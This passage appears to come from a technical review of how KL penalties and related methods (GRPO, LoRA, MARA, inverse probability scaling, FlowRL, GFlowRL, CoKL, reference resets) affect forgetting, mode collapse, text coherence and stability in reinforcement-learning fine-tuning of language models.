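The run shows that KL does not always keep rising without a penalty. One likely reason is that a prompt contributes nothing to the GRPO update once all its sampled responses earn the same reward. As the policy masters more prompts, fewer of them contribute, and noise in the remaining updates can raise or lower the divergence. However, the KL curve does not show whether the text stayed readable. The policy could also replace one pattern in its text with another without increasing its divergence from the initial model.

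### Learning from one's own samples

Two research groups investigated why reward-driven training often changes a model so little. Both compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with GRPO and no KL penalty and others with supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier ability.

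To find out what predicts this forgetting, they built a small image task that they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained a network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on whether digits were even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. This left many equally good solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained nearly all the differences in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). Reverse KL did almost as well at 0.93, while measures of how far the parameters had moved reached at most 0.58. The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

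Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the small drift came from learning from mistakes or from training on the policy's own samples. A simple algorithm that used only the policy's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models drifted like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the samples mattered. Training on its own samples mostly reweights responses the model already gives, whereas training on another model's answers can move it arbitrarily far from where it started. In the image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the effect does not require rewards.

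Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested the penalty directly and found that GRPO with β = 0 achieved about the same balance of learning and forgetting as GRPO with β = 0.05, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. For smaller models, they also measured the forward KL divergence. The table gives their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the average accuracy lost on other tasks, in percentage points.

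| Training method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 1.5 nats, 0.6 points lost | 0.4 nats, 0.5 points lost | 34.9 nats, 0.9 points lost |
| Imitating its own correct answers, sampled once | 25.0 nats, 3.0 points lost | 3.0 nats, 14.0 points lost | 896 nats, 19.5 points lost |
| Imitating a larger model's correct answers | 47.8 nats, 6.2 points lost | 9.2 nats, 11.9 points lost | 847 nats, 29.5 points lost |

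GRPO drifted least on every task, but KL is a poorer guide to forgetting here than in the image task. GRPO moved the model 34.9 nats on arithmetic puzzles and cost it almost nothing elsewhere, while imitation moved it only 3.0 nats on general knowledge and cost 14 points. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52. (The −ln p minimum is for reverse KL, so it does not apply to these figures.)

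The second row of the table is surprising because imitating a model's own correct answers should cause little drift. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, theirs has the lowest KL divergence from the model. The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on them for two rounds, so the model learned those particular sentences instead of the underlying distribution. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they generated new answers at the start of each round. Keeping drift small therefore depends on renewing the samples as the policy changes, even with a good target.

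This protection has limits. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Both groups used rewards that checked for correct answers, and neither measured how readable the models' writing was. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy also learned from its own samples, but it still ended up producing gibberish because its reward favoured gibberish at every step.

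### Low-rank adapters

Training fewer parameters can also limit drift. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, full fine-tuning trains 4 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains 64,000.

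Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. KL divergence grew with adapter rank in all three families, and models with ranks of 64 or more drifted about ten times as far as those with ranks of 16 or less. The KL penalty used k3 in the loss, with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference to accuracy at any rank and, according to the listed times, shortened training by 5% to 11% on average.

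They also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both adapter runs stayed about ten times closer to the reference model than the corresponding full fine-tuning runs, whereas the KL penalty reduced the divergence only modestly.

| | Final reward with the penalty | Final reward without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter of rank 16 | Just under 4 | Just under 4 |
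| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 0 |

The full fine-tuning run on Gemma and the OLMo-2-7B run both had no KL penalty (β = 0), but only the Gemma run's reward collapsed. Rottman and colleagues used one random seed, 300 training steps and the same learning rate throughout, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapse. Their results still suggest that when a LoRA run stays coherent without a KL penalty, the adapter may be part of the reason, and that the same recipe could fail with full fine-tuning.

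## Mode collapse in text that is still coherent

A policy can produce well-written text, stay close to its reference model and still give nearly the same answer every time. If the reference model uses ten methods equally often, a policy that always uses one of them can have a KL divergence from the reference of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the whole response. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent this narrowing. Whether it can depends first on the target distribution, because if the target is narrow, even perfect training will produce a narrow policy.

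### Targets that are narrow from the start

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask what policy a completely successful run would produce. They call a target multimodal if all high-reward responses have a high probability, and show that common settings often rule this out. They mainly use the ratio of two responses' probabilities under p\*, in which Z cancels.

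Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The reference model produces the common one with probability 0.09, the rare one with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer otherwise. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Target, β = 1 | 21% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Target, β = 0.2 | 85% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
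| Target, β = 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Both solutions are weighted by the same factor, exp(1/β), so their odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β. A weaker penalty moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but never from the common solution to the rare one.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this example, since the rare solution's share rises from 1% to 10% and a batch of 16 samples would include it about four times out of five. But when rewards are equal, the objective preserves the reference model's odds between the solutions, even if those odds are 10,000 to 1.

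Unequal rewards can reduce diversity far more. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, and they score 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target distribution favours the higher-scoring response by e^(0.1/0.001) = e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are only 2.7 to 1. A learned reward model can easily give two equally good answers scores that differ by 0.1.

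The response with the higher reward can also be the less likely one under the reference model. If the rare solution scores 1.0 and the common one 0.9, they are equally likely when β = 0.1/ln 9, or 0.046. Halving β makes the rare solution nine times as likely as the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two groups of good ones. The formula predicted that the more likely group in the target distribution would change at β = 0.132, and in the trained policy it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A developer could tune β to balance one such pair, but no single value will balance all of the many good responses to a real prompt.

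Changing the direction of the penalty helps less than its reputation suggests. With a forward KL penalty, the target becomes

β × π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. For the two responses that score 1.0 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 200 to 1. That is vastly milder than e¹⁰⁰, but the lower-scoring response still gets only half a percent.

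### Nonzero is not the same as useful

Two recent papers nonetheless offer proofs that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy, which therefore "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The algebra is right, but that probability can be tiny. In the e¹⁰⁰ example, the lower-scoring response keeps a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it will never be sampled in practice. A standard language model also gives every token a nonzero probability without any penalty, so even a policy that writes the same sentence in practically every sample would meet this criterion.

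*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the stronger claim that collapse incurs a KL penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning. It covers training without known answers, where a response earns reward for agreeing with the majority of samples. A policy can then score perfectly by always giving the same answer. The proposed method excludes the answer tokens from both the reward signal and the KL penalty, so the policy would have to make its reasoning uniform to exploit the reward.

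The proof assumes that collapsed reasoning deviates from the reference model at a fixed fraction of positions. This is plausible for a policy that repeats the same words, but a policy can also settle on one method and keep varying the wording. If the reference model uses that method 10% of the time, always using it adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence, whether the solution has 100 tokens or 10,000. With β = 0.001, a tiny advantage in reward would outweigh the resulting penalty of 0.0023.

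### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues derive a remedy from the same ratio. For two good responses to be equally likely in the target, the one that the reference model finds less likely needs extra reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reward. Among the sampled responses above it, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

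r(z) + β × ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

and responses below it keep their original reward. In the 9-to-1 example with β = 0.1, the common solution is the anchor and still earns 1. The rare one earns 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.22, and the target gives them equal shares.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one run. With MARA, it learned in many runs to give both almost equally often, with no loss of correctness.

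They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten answers to each creative prompt in a test set. A different reward model scored these answers.

| | Training reward | Score from the other reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Difference in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
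| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in variety are modest. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version stands out at all. Neither version restored the original spread of meanings. On a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 high-scoring molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569. A coarser measure that groups similar molecules showed no improvement.

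MARA has a potential cost for coherence that these tests barely touch. If we subtract the usual KL penalty from the new reward, π_ref(y) cancels and leaves

r(z) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(z) )

The reference model's probability for the response itself no longer appears, so above the threshold the penalty works like an entropy bonus. In the three-response maths problem used to explain trajectory balance, the clear correct solution and the garbled correct one would have equal shares of the target, instead of 39 to 1. If grading depends only on the final answer, the counting argument for a reference model applies again, provided training finds the garbled solutions.

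The chat experiment was less likely to produce incoherent text than a maths run would be, because its reward model scored the whole response. The higher scores from the second reward model suggest that the text stayed readable. Long reasoning in which only the final answer is checked would be a much harder test of coherence.

### Losing variety after every answer is right

In the random-number experiment, rewards are equal, so the target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, but a run that settles on 2 reverses those odds, so training must be able to narrow a policy by itself.

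Sampling noise is one cause of mode collapse. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that learns to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one. They prove that without a KL penalty, the policy's choices among valid next steps become less even on average, and continue to do so even after every path it generates is valid.

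Suppose a policy chooses between two valid steps, A and B, with equal probability. If it samples A, the update makes it slightly more likely to sample A again. As with the pointless phrases that GRPO can spread by chance, these changes cancel on average, but once a step is very rare, it is seldom sampled and has few chances to recover. In the experiment, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each pair of endpoints. Its accuracy on new problems also began to fall.

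Their algorithm gives every valid path a reward of 1 without subtracting an average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so this drift stops once all the responses in a group are correct, but it can continue on prompts that the policy solves only some of the time.

With a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues show that the policy settles where each next step k that it still uses has probability proportional to

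π_ref(k) × exp( v(k)/β )

Here v(k) is the chance that a path through k is valid. Equally good steps keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so the penalty restores variety lost to noise. But it also limits the probability of a good step that the reference model rarely takes. If the only valid step has a reference probability of 1%, its probability rises to only 7% with β = 0.5, compared with 99.6% with β = 0.1. In the experiments, stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains conflicting reports about the penalty, since it helps when the base model is already capable and hinders training when the base model is weak.

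They found that Q-learning could avoid this compromise. It trains the model to predict the future reward of each step, and all valid steps ended up with the same score. However, it needed feedback on individual steps and failed when it received feedback only on the final result.

### Why a small β can favour one reliable answer

A limited model can also narrow because a higher pass rate outweighs a much greater distance from the ideal distribution. This happened in Dymetman's toy case with five outputs once λ was large. At β = 0.001, where λ is 1,000, one extra percentage point of pass rate offsets 10 nats, which is enough to offset narrowing from 22,000 equally likely solutions to one.

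Repeating one solution is easy for a language model, since it only has to learn the next token at each position. Keeping all the correct solutions in their original proportions while excluding every wrong one is much harder. To do this, the model has to adjust its probabilities at every branching point according to which continuations will eventually pass the check. For some simple checks, no standard language model can represent the resulting distribution.

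Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A string passes if its last token equals its first, so 9 of the 27 possible strings pass. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when generating the last. Training starts from a base model whose strings pass about 35% of the time.

| λ | Most probable strings after training |
| --- | --- |
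| 2 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 000: 97% |
| 100 | 000: 99.6% |

The policy learns to copy the previous token because this guarantees a pass without any memory. At λ = 100, it passes almost every time but has lost nearly everything else the base model could do correctly. Other policies with the same limited memory are far closer to the ideal distribution but less accurate. The one with the lowest forward KL divergence from the ideal passes 39% of the time.

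Limited memory explains only part of the collapse. A policy that starts with any of the three tokens and then copies it also passes every time. It is closer to the base model than a policy that writes only 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every λ. The final step from three strings to one must therefore come from the path gradient ascent took.

Dymetman saw a similar effect in a model with enough memory to represent the ideal distribution exactly. When training started from the base model with a large λ, the early push towards passing strings led the policy to a narrow solution. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β gradually, although the evidence comes from a problem with 27 strings.

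It also suggests not making β smaller than necessary. For a pass/fail reward, the λ that gives a target pass rate μ is

λ = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − q)/q )

where q is the reference model's pass rate. If q is 10%, a target of 90% requires β = 0.23, and even 99.9% requires only β = 0.11. Going down to 0.001 adds almost nothing to the target's accuracy, but it makes small differences in reliability about 100 times as important relative to KL divergence.

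### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to a feedback loop in reward maximisation itself. They look at outcomes, such as final answers, which a model can reach through many different texts. In an idealised model with one adjustable logit per outcome, they prove that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

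p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. A common outcome comes up more often in the samples, so its logit receives more updates.

Suppose A has probability 0.35, B has 0.15, and a failure has 0.5. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and the failure earns 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. The log-odds of A against B then grow at a rate of 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.10, so A pulls further ahead of B although both earn the same reward. If training continues under these equations, the odds of A against B rise from 7 to 3 to about 13 to 1 when failures are down to 1%, and to about 39 to 1 when they are down to 0.1%.

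The effect is real in this model, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it when they call collapse inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, whatever their initial values. In the example, A gains on B only because failures keep the advantages above zero, and this gain slows as failures become rare.

The result also depends on the type of update. A natural-gradient update measures step size by the change in the distribution rather than in the parameters. The log-odds of A over B then change at the rate r(A) − r(B), so outcomes with equal rewards keep their odds of 7 to 3. Adding a KL penalty to the objective also changes the result. If the starting policy is the reference model, the optimum with the penalty has A and B at 7 to 3, even if A pulls ahead early in training.

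Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the same idealised model, the logit of outcome i then changes at the rate

r(i) − p(i) × R

where R is the sum of all the rewards. In the example R is 2, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 and B's at 0.7. B catches up, and the policy ends with 50% on each and no failures. In general, it settles where each probability is proportional to the reward. This is reward-proportional training with a target proportional to r itself, not to an exponential of r, so rewards cannot be negative.

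In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. If a group of eight responses contains answer A five times, answer B once and two failures, A's reward becomes 1/(5/8), or 1.6, B's becomes 8, and the failures stay at 0. The mean is 2, so A now has a negative advantage although it is correct, and the update strongly favours B. The method sets a floor under the estimated frequency to keep very rare answers from dominating.

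They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers. The model proposes causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that fit a view from above, or Boolean formulas that fit a set of observations. The benchmark lists every valid answer, and the recovery rate is the share of those answers that appears in the model's samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean formulas |
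| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These improvements are large and averaged over five random seeds. FlowRL did about as poorly as GRPO here, although judges had rated FlowRL's maths solutions as more varied. One likely reason is that FlowRL's target includes the reference model, so equally valid answers keep their original odds instead of becoming equally likely.

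Group size and the frequency floor considerably affected recovery on the causal puzzles. With four responses per group, recovery was 17.6%, barely better than ordinary GRPO. The 43.9% came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2, the best of 15 combinations. With groups of 32 and the same floor, recovery fell to 25.6%.

Sinha and colleagues argue that with their scaling, a KL penalty is "no longer required to prevent collapse". This is true in the idealised model, but it concerns the spread of outcomes rather than the coherence of the text. Their language experiments kept a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and trained only a rank-16 adapter. The molecule experiments also kept the policy near a pretrained model to ensure valid chemistry. The grid-world experiments used an entropy bonus instead, but they did not generate text. None of these results show that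 a language model would stay coherent without the penalty.

In the theory, all texts that lead to the same outcome have the same scaled reward, so a garbled explanation receives the same reward as a clear one. In one grid experiment, the policy continued to reach both outcomes but used only a few of the routes to each. A language model could similarly give many different answers but justify each one the same way every time.

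The method also needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. Final answers are easy to compare, but eight essays will probably all differ. Every estimated frequency is then 1/8, so every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor.

### Changing what the divergence protects

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to reverse KL, arguing that its mode-seeking behaviour makes GRPO reinforce the first successful solution it finds. The paper's method, DMPO, builds a target distribution over each group of samples and approximates a forward KL divergence to that target.

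GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same distribution whether training minimises forward or reverse KL. Dymetman's experiment shows why the direction can still matter when the policy is limited, because there is then a trade-off between covering all the correct solutions, which forward KL favours, and avoiding wrong ones, which reverse KL favours. Dymetman also cites experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues that used divergences between forward and reverse KL. Moving towards forward KL increased coverage and reduced precision.

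A forward KL penalty towards the reference model, which is a different technique from DMPO's, can lead to a much lower pass rate than a reverse KL penalty. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time and β is 0.1. The optimal policy passes 99.96% of the time with reverse KL but only 91% with forward KL, because forward KL also penalises the policy for dropping the reference model's wrong answers.

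Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) avoid this drawback in *The Choice of Divergence* by applying the divergence only where the reference model already does well. Before training, their method, DPH-RL, samples several responses to each prompt and sorts the prompts by how many responses are correct. On hard prompts, the policy learns from the reward with no KL term. On prompts the reference model nearly always solves, the policy ignores the reward and minimises either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on how far two distributions are from their average.

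With forward KL, this second part amounts to imitating one stored correct response per prompt, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. This also saves computation because the reference model does not have to run during training.

The DPH-RL experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. Training with reverse KL or with no KL term lowered pass@k, and the trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Another test used a model built to write database queries in several styles. After training with reverse KL, its 32 samples per problem all used one style, while training with forward KL preserved several.

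DPH-RL changes both the direction of the divergence and the prompts it applies to, so comparing it with ordinary GRPO cannot show which change matters more. Rehearsing fluent solutions might also help keep the prose readable, but pass@k and counts of query styles do not measure readability.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* narrows the constraint in another way. Its method, CoKL, splits the forward KL divergence into three parts, which measure changes in the pass rate, the mix of correct responses, and the mix of wrong responses. It keeps only the second part.

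In the earlier example, the reference model writes the common solution 9% of the time, the rare one 1% and wrong answers 90%. If training changes these shares to 72%, 8% and 20%, the full forward KL divergence is at least 1.15 nats, but CoKL's penalty is zero because the ratio of common to rare solutions is still 9 to 1. If the policy instead reaches the same pass rate with 79.2% common and 0.8% rare solutions, the penalty is 0.14 nats. Higher accuracy therefore adds no penalty as long as the correct solutions stay in proportion. The method estimates the penalty from stored correct responses by the reference model and new correct responses by the policy. In simulations and in training on a sequence of tasks, it balanced learning and retention better than existing KL penalties.

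MARA and inverse probability scaling aim to make good answers equally likely, while CoKL keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. CoKL therefore won't make a rare solution common, but it does keep the preference for clear text over garbled text when both lead to the correct answer. If the reference model writes 39 clear correct solutions for every garbled one, the optimal policy under CoKL does too. CoKL doesn't constrain the wording of wrong answers, which could degrade for as long as the policy still produces them.

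## Stability over long training runs

Text can lose coherence and variety even when training runs smoothly, but a run can also fail outright. Gradients explode, the reward crashes, and the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint. A common argument for the KL penalty is that it prevents such failures, even when a reliable checker supplies the reward. Reward-proportional methods include the reference model in the target distribution instead of using a penalty, and several of their runs have still failed.

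### Exploding gradients in FlowRL

FlowRL trains a small network alongside the language model to predict ln Z for each prompt. In the GFlowRL paper, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft examined the public log of a FlowRL run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The gradient norm had a median of about 1,100 and a maximum of almost 10¹⁷, and it exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, starting at step 106. With GRPO and GFlowRL, the norm never rose above 6.2.

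FlowRL still produced a working model, probably because training code usually shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit (1 in Liu and colleagues' settings). A gradient with a norm of a million then causes no larger a step than one with a norm of 1. But shrinking a gradient doesn't change its direction, so a single badly scaled response can still outweigh the rest of the batch.

Liu and colleagues blame the small network. It starts from random values and has a few hundred steps to learn ln Z for every kind of prompt, whereas the language model starts out well trained and needs only modest changes. To test whether the network learned anything useful, they replaced its predictions with random numbers that had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the trained network.

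That result is less surprising given the sizes of the terms in FlowRL's loss. The reward term is often around plus or minus 15, so a random number that usually falls between −1.5 and 2.5 makes little difference. The result also did not hold for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the random numbers lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%.

The mean and spread were chosen to match the network's actual predictions. Predictions of that size cannot by themselves produce gradients of a million, so the explosions may come from rare extreme predictions or from the gradients of the network's parameters.

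### Estimating Z from the samples

GFlowRL removes the network and estimates ln Z for each prompt by averaging λr + ln π_ref − ln π_old over the 16 responses already sampled for training.

Suppose λ is 8, the policy still equals the reference model, and 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The log-probabilities cancel, so the estimate of ln Z is 8 × 4/16 = 2. The gap is 2 − 8 = −6 for a correct response and 2 − 0 = +2 for a wrong one, so the update makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. If the true pass rate is also 25%, the true value of ln Z is ln(0.75 + 0.25 × e⁸), or about 6.6. The estimate is too low by 4.6. This error equals the KL divergence from the policy to the target, so it disappears as the policy reaches the target. Until then it does little harm, because the estimate only acts as a baseline, much like the group average in GRPO.

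GFlowRL also limits the gap to a fixed range, so that no single response can dominate an update. The range extends further on the positive side. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a positive gap marks a response that the policy produces too often, so the wider limit leaves more room to lower the probability of wrong responses. They say instead that it leaves more room to raise the probability of correct ones.

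Without this clipping, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0% and the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.60. Since 0.60 is still far below FlowRL's gradient norms, removing the network is more likely than the clipping to have stopped the explosions.

The table shows average accuracy on mathematics. The models in the last two rows are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process a token, and this makes training noisier.

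| Model | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL | Length of GFlowRL run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% | Up to 300 steps |
| 32B | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% | Up to 300 steps |
| 30B, mixture of experts | 75.8% | Failed to converge | 78.3% | Up to 100 steps |
| 235B, mixture of experts | 82.4% | Failed to converge | 83.4% | 30 steps |

FlowRL also failed to converge on a task with noisier rewards, where GFlowRL trained stably.

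FlowRL's target included the reference model in all these runs, so including it was not enough to prevent the failures. A stronger reference term might have helped, since dividing by response length leaves FlowRL's term with little influence. The term may have even less influence in GFlowRL. The paper lists clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. If these are the limits on the gap, the gaps of −6 and +2 in the example would shrink to −0.2 and +0.28, and a drift of 0.05 nats per token would change neither clipped value. This would also explain why accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as λ varied between 1 and 15.

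The GFlowRL runs are too short to show whether the method is stable over long training. The 235-billion-parameter run ended after 30 steps because of limited computing power, while the model was still improving. In the public FlowRL log, gradient explosions began only after more than 90 steps.

### Few openings and wrong lengths

Well-behaved gradients do not ensure that a policy reaches its target. In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write arithmetic expressions that equal 24. About 6,400 correct expressions exist within the task's limits, so they could count how many the policy had found. The target included a frozen reference model, as in their other experiments.

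The baseline used trajectory balance and a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples for reuse in training. The buffer favoured samples with high rewards.

| Loss | Samples in the buffer | Correct | Different correct expressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory balance | Highest rewards | 100% | 5 |
| Trajectory balance | Chosen for reward and variety | 99.6% | 642 |
| The new loss, RapTB | Chosen for reward and variety | 99.4% | 1,337 |
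| Trajectory balance | Drawn from the full list of answers | 91.9% | 5,198 |

The last row shows that trajectory balance can spread probability widely if the samples cover the target. With the usual buffer, the policy trained repeatedly on a few early successes.

Wang, Lu and Wang also blame the single score at the end of each response. That score is the training signal for every token, so the first tokens of a few successful expressions repeatedly gain probability, while other openings get little training. RapTB keeps trajectory balance and adds a target for each partial response, based on the rewards that appear later in the same response.

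The responses had the wrong lengths as well as the wrong openings. On a molecule-design task with a limit of 15 tokens, 86% of the valid molecules from a model trained with trajectory balance had five tokens or fewer, and only 1.3% had 11 or more. An older alternative, subtrajectory balance, applies the balance condition to every stretch of a response. A model trained with this loss to write a sentence from a few given words ran to the 20-token limit every time. Its log-probability of stopping had fallen 28 nats below the reference model's.

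One failure of coherence, sentences that never ended, occurred even though the training target included the reference model. This happened because the loss combines many overlapping conditions that all involve the probability of stopping, so training could reduce the total error by distorting that probability instead of improving the choice of words.

### Why a fixed reference model can stall a run

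Reward-maximising runs with a KL penalty have gone on for much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained for over 10,000 steps, with its reference model replaced regularly. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) used a similar approach to investigate whether prolonged training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes its existing good answers more frequent.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on verifiable rewards with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective. Replacing the reference model is meant to prevent this.

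The survey's formula for the update shows how this can happen. When GRPO puts the k3 estimate in the loss, the push on each sampled token is approximately

A + β × (u − 1)

where A is the response's advantage and u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. At the start u is 1, so only the reward matters. Suppose that β is 0.01 and that the policy has learned to avoid a certain token, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.01. Then u is 50, and whenever the policy does sample the token, the penalty pushes it up with a force of 0.49.

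As training continues, the reward's share of the update shrinks. Once all the responses to a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero and only the penalty acts on that prompt. If 90% of the prompts in a batch are like this, most of the batch only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Progress stops when the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's, even if the policy could still learn from the remaining prompts.

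*RAGEN v2* describes a related imbalance in agents, models that act over several turns. When rewards hardly vary, regularisation terms dominate the updates and erase differences in how the model reasons about different inputs. The paper addresses this by training on the prompts whose rewards vary most.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodic resets, in which the developers replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. They keep the KL penalty between resets because it helps prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes so certain of each next token that it stops exploring. In these experiments, the penalty did this more reliably than a higher sampling temperature or the changes to GRPO in a variant called DAPO.

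If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the policy at the first reset is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). That policy becomes the new reference model, so the next optimum is proportional to π_ref × exp(2r/β). After n periods the weight on reward is n/β, the same as in a single run with a KL coefficient of β/n.

For example, suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.5. The pass rate at the end of each period is 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. If a clear correct solution was 39 times as likely as a garbled but correct one at the start, it still is at the end, because both received the same reward throughout.

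Real training never reaches the optimum exactly. A change in style that occurs before a reset becomes part of the new reference model, and the KL penalty then discourages training from reversing it. This may have happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing. Resets therefore suit a developer who wants stable training more than one who wants to preserve the original model's prose.

A KL penalty and reference resets also have limits as a way to prolong progress. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that gains from ProRL, which used both, diminished after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or even began to decline. Drift from the reference model therefore cannot be the only thing that ends progress. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increases the number of sampled responses instead of only adding steps.

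### Long runs without a penalty

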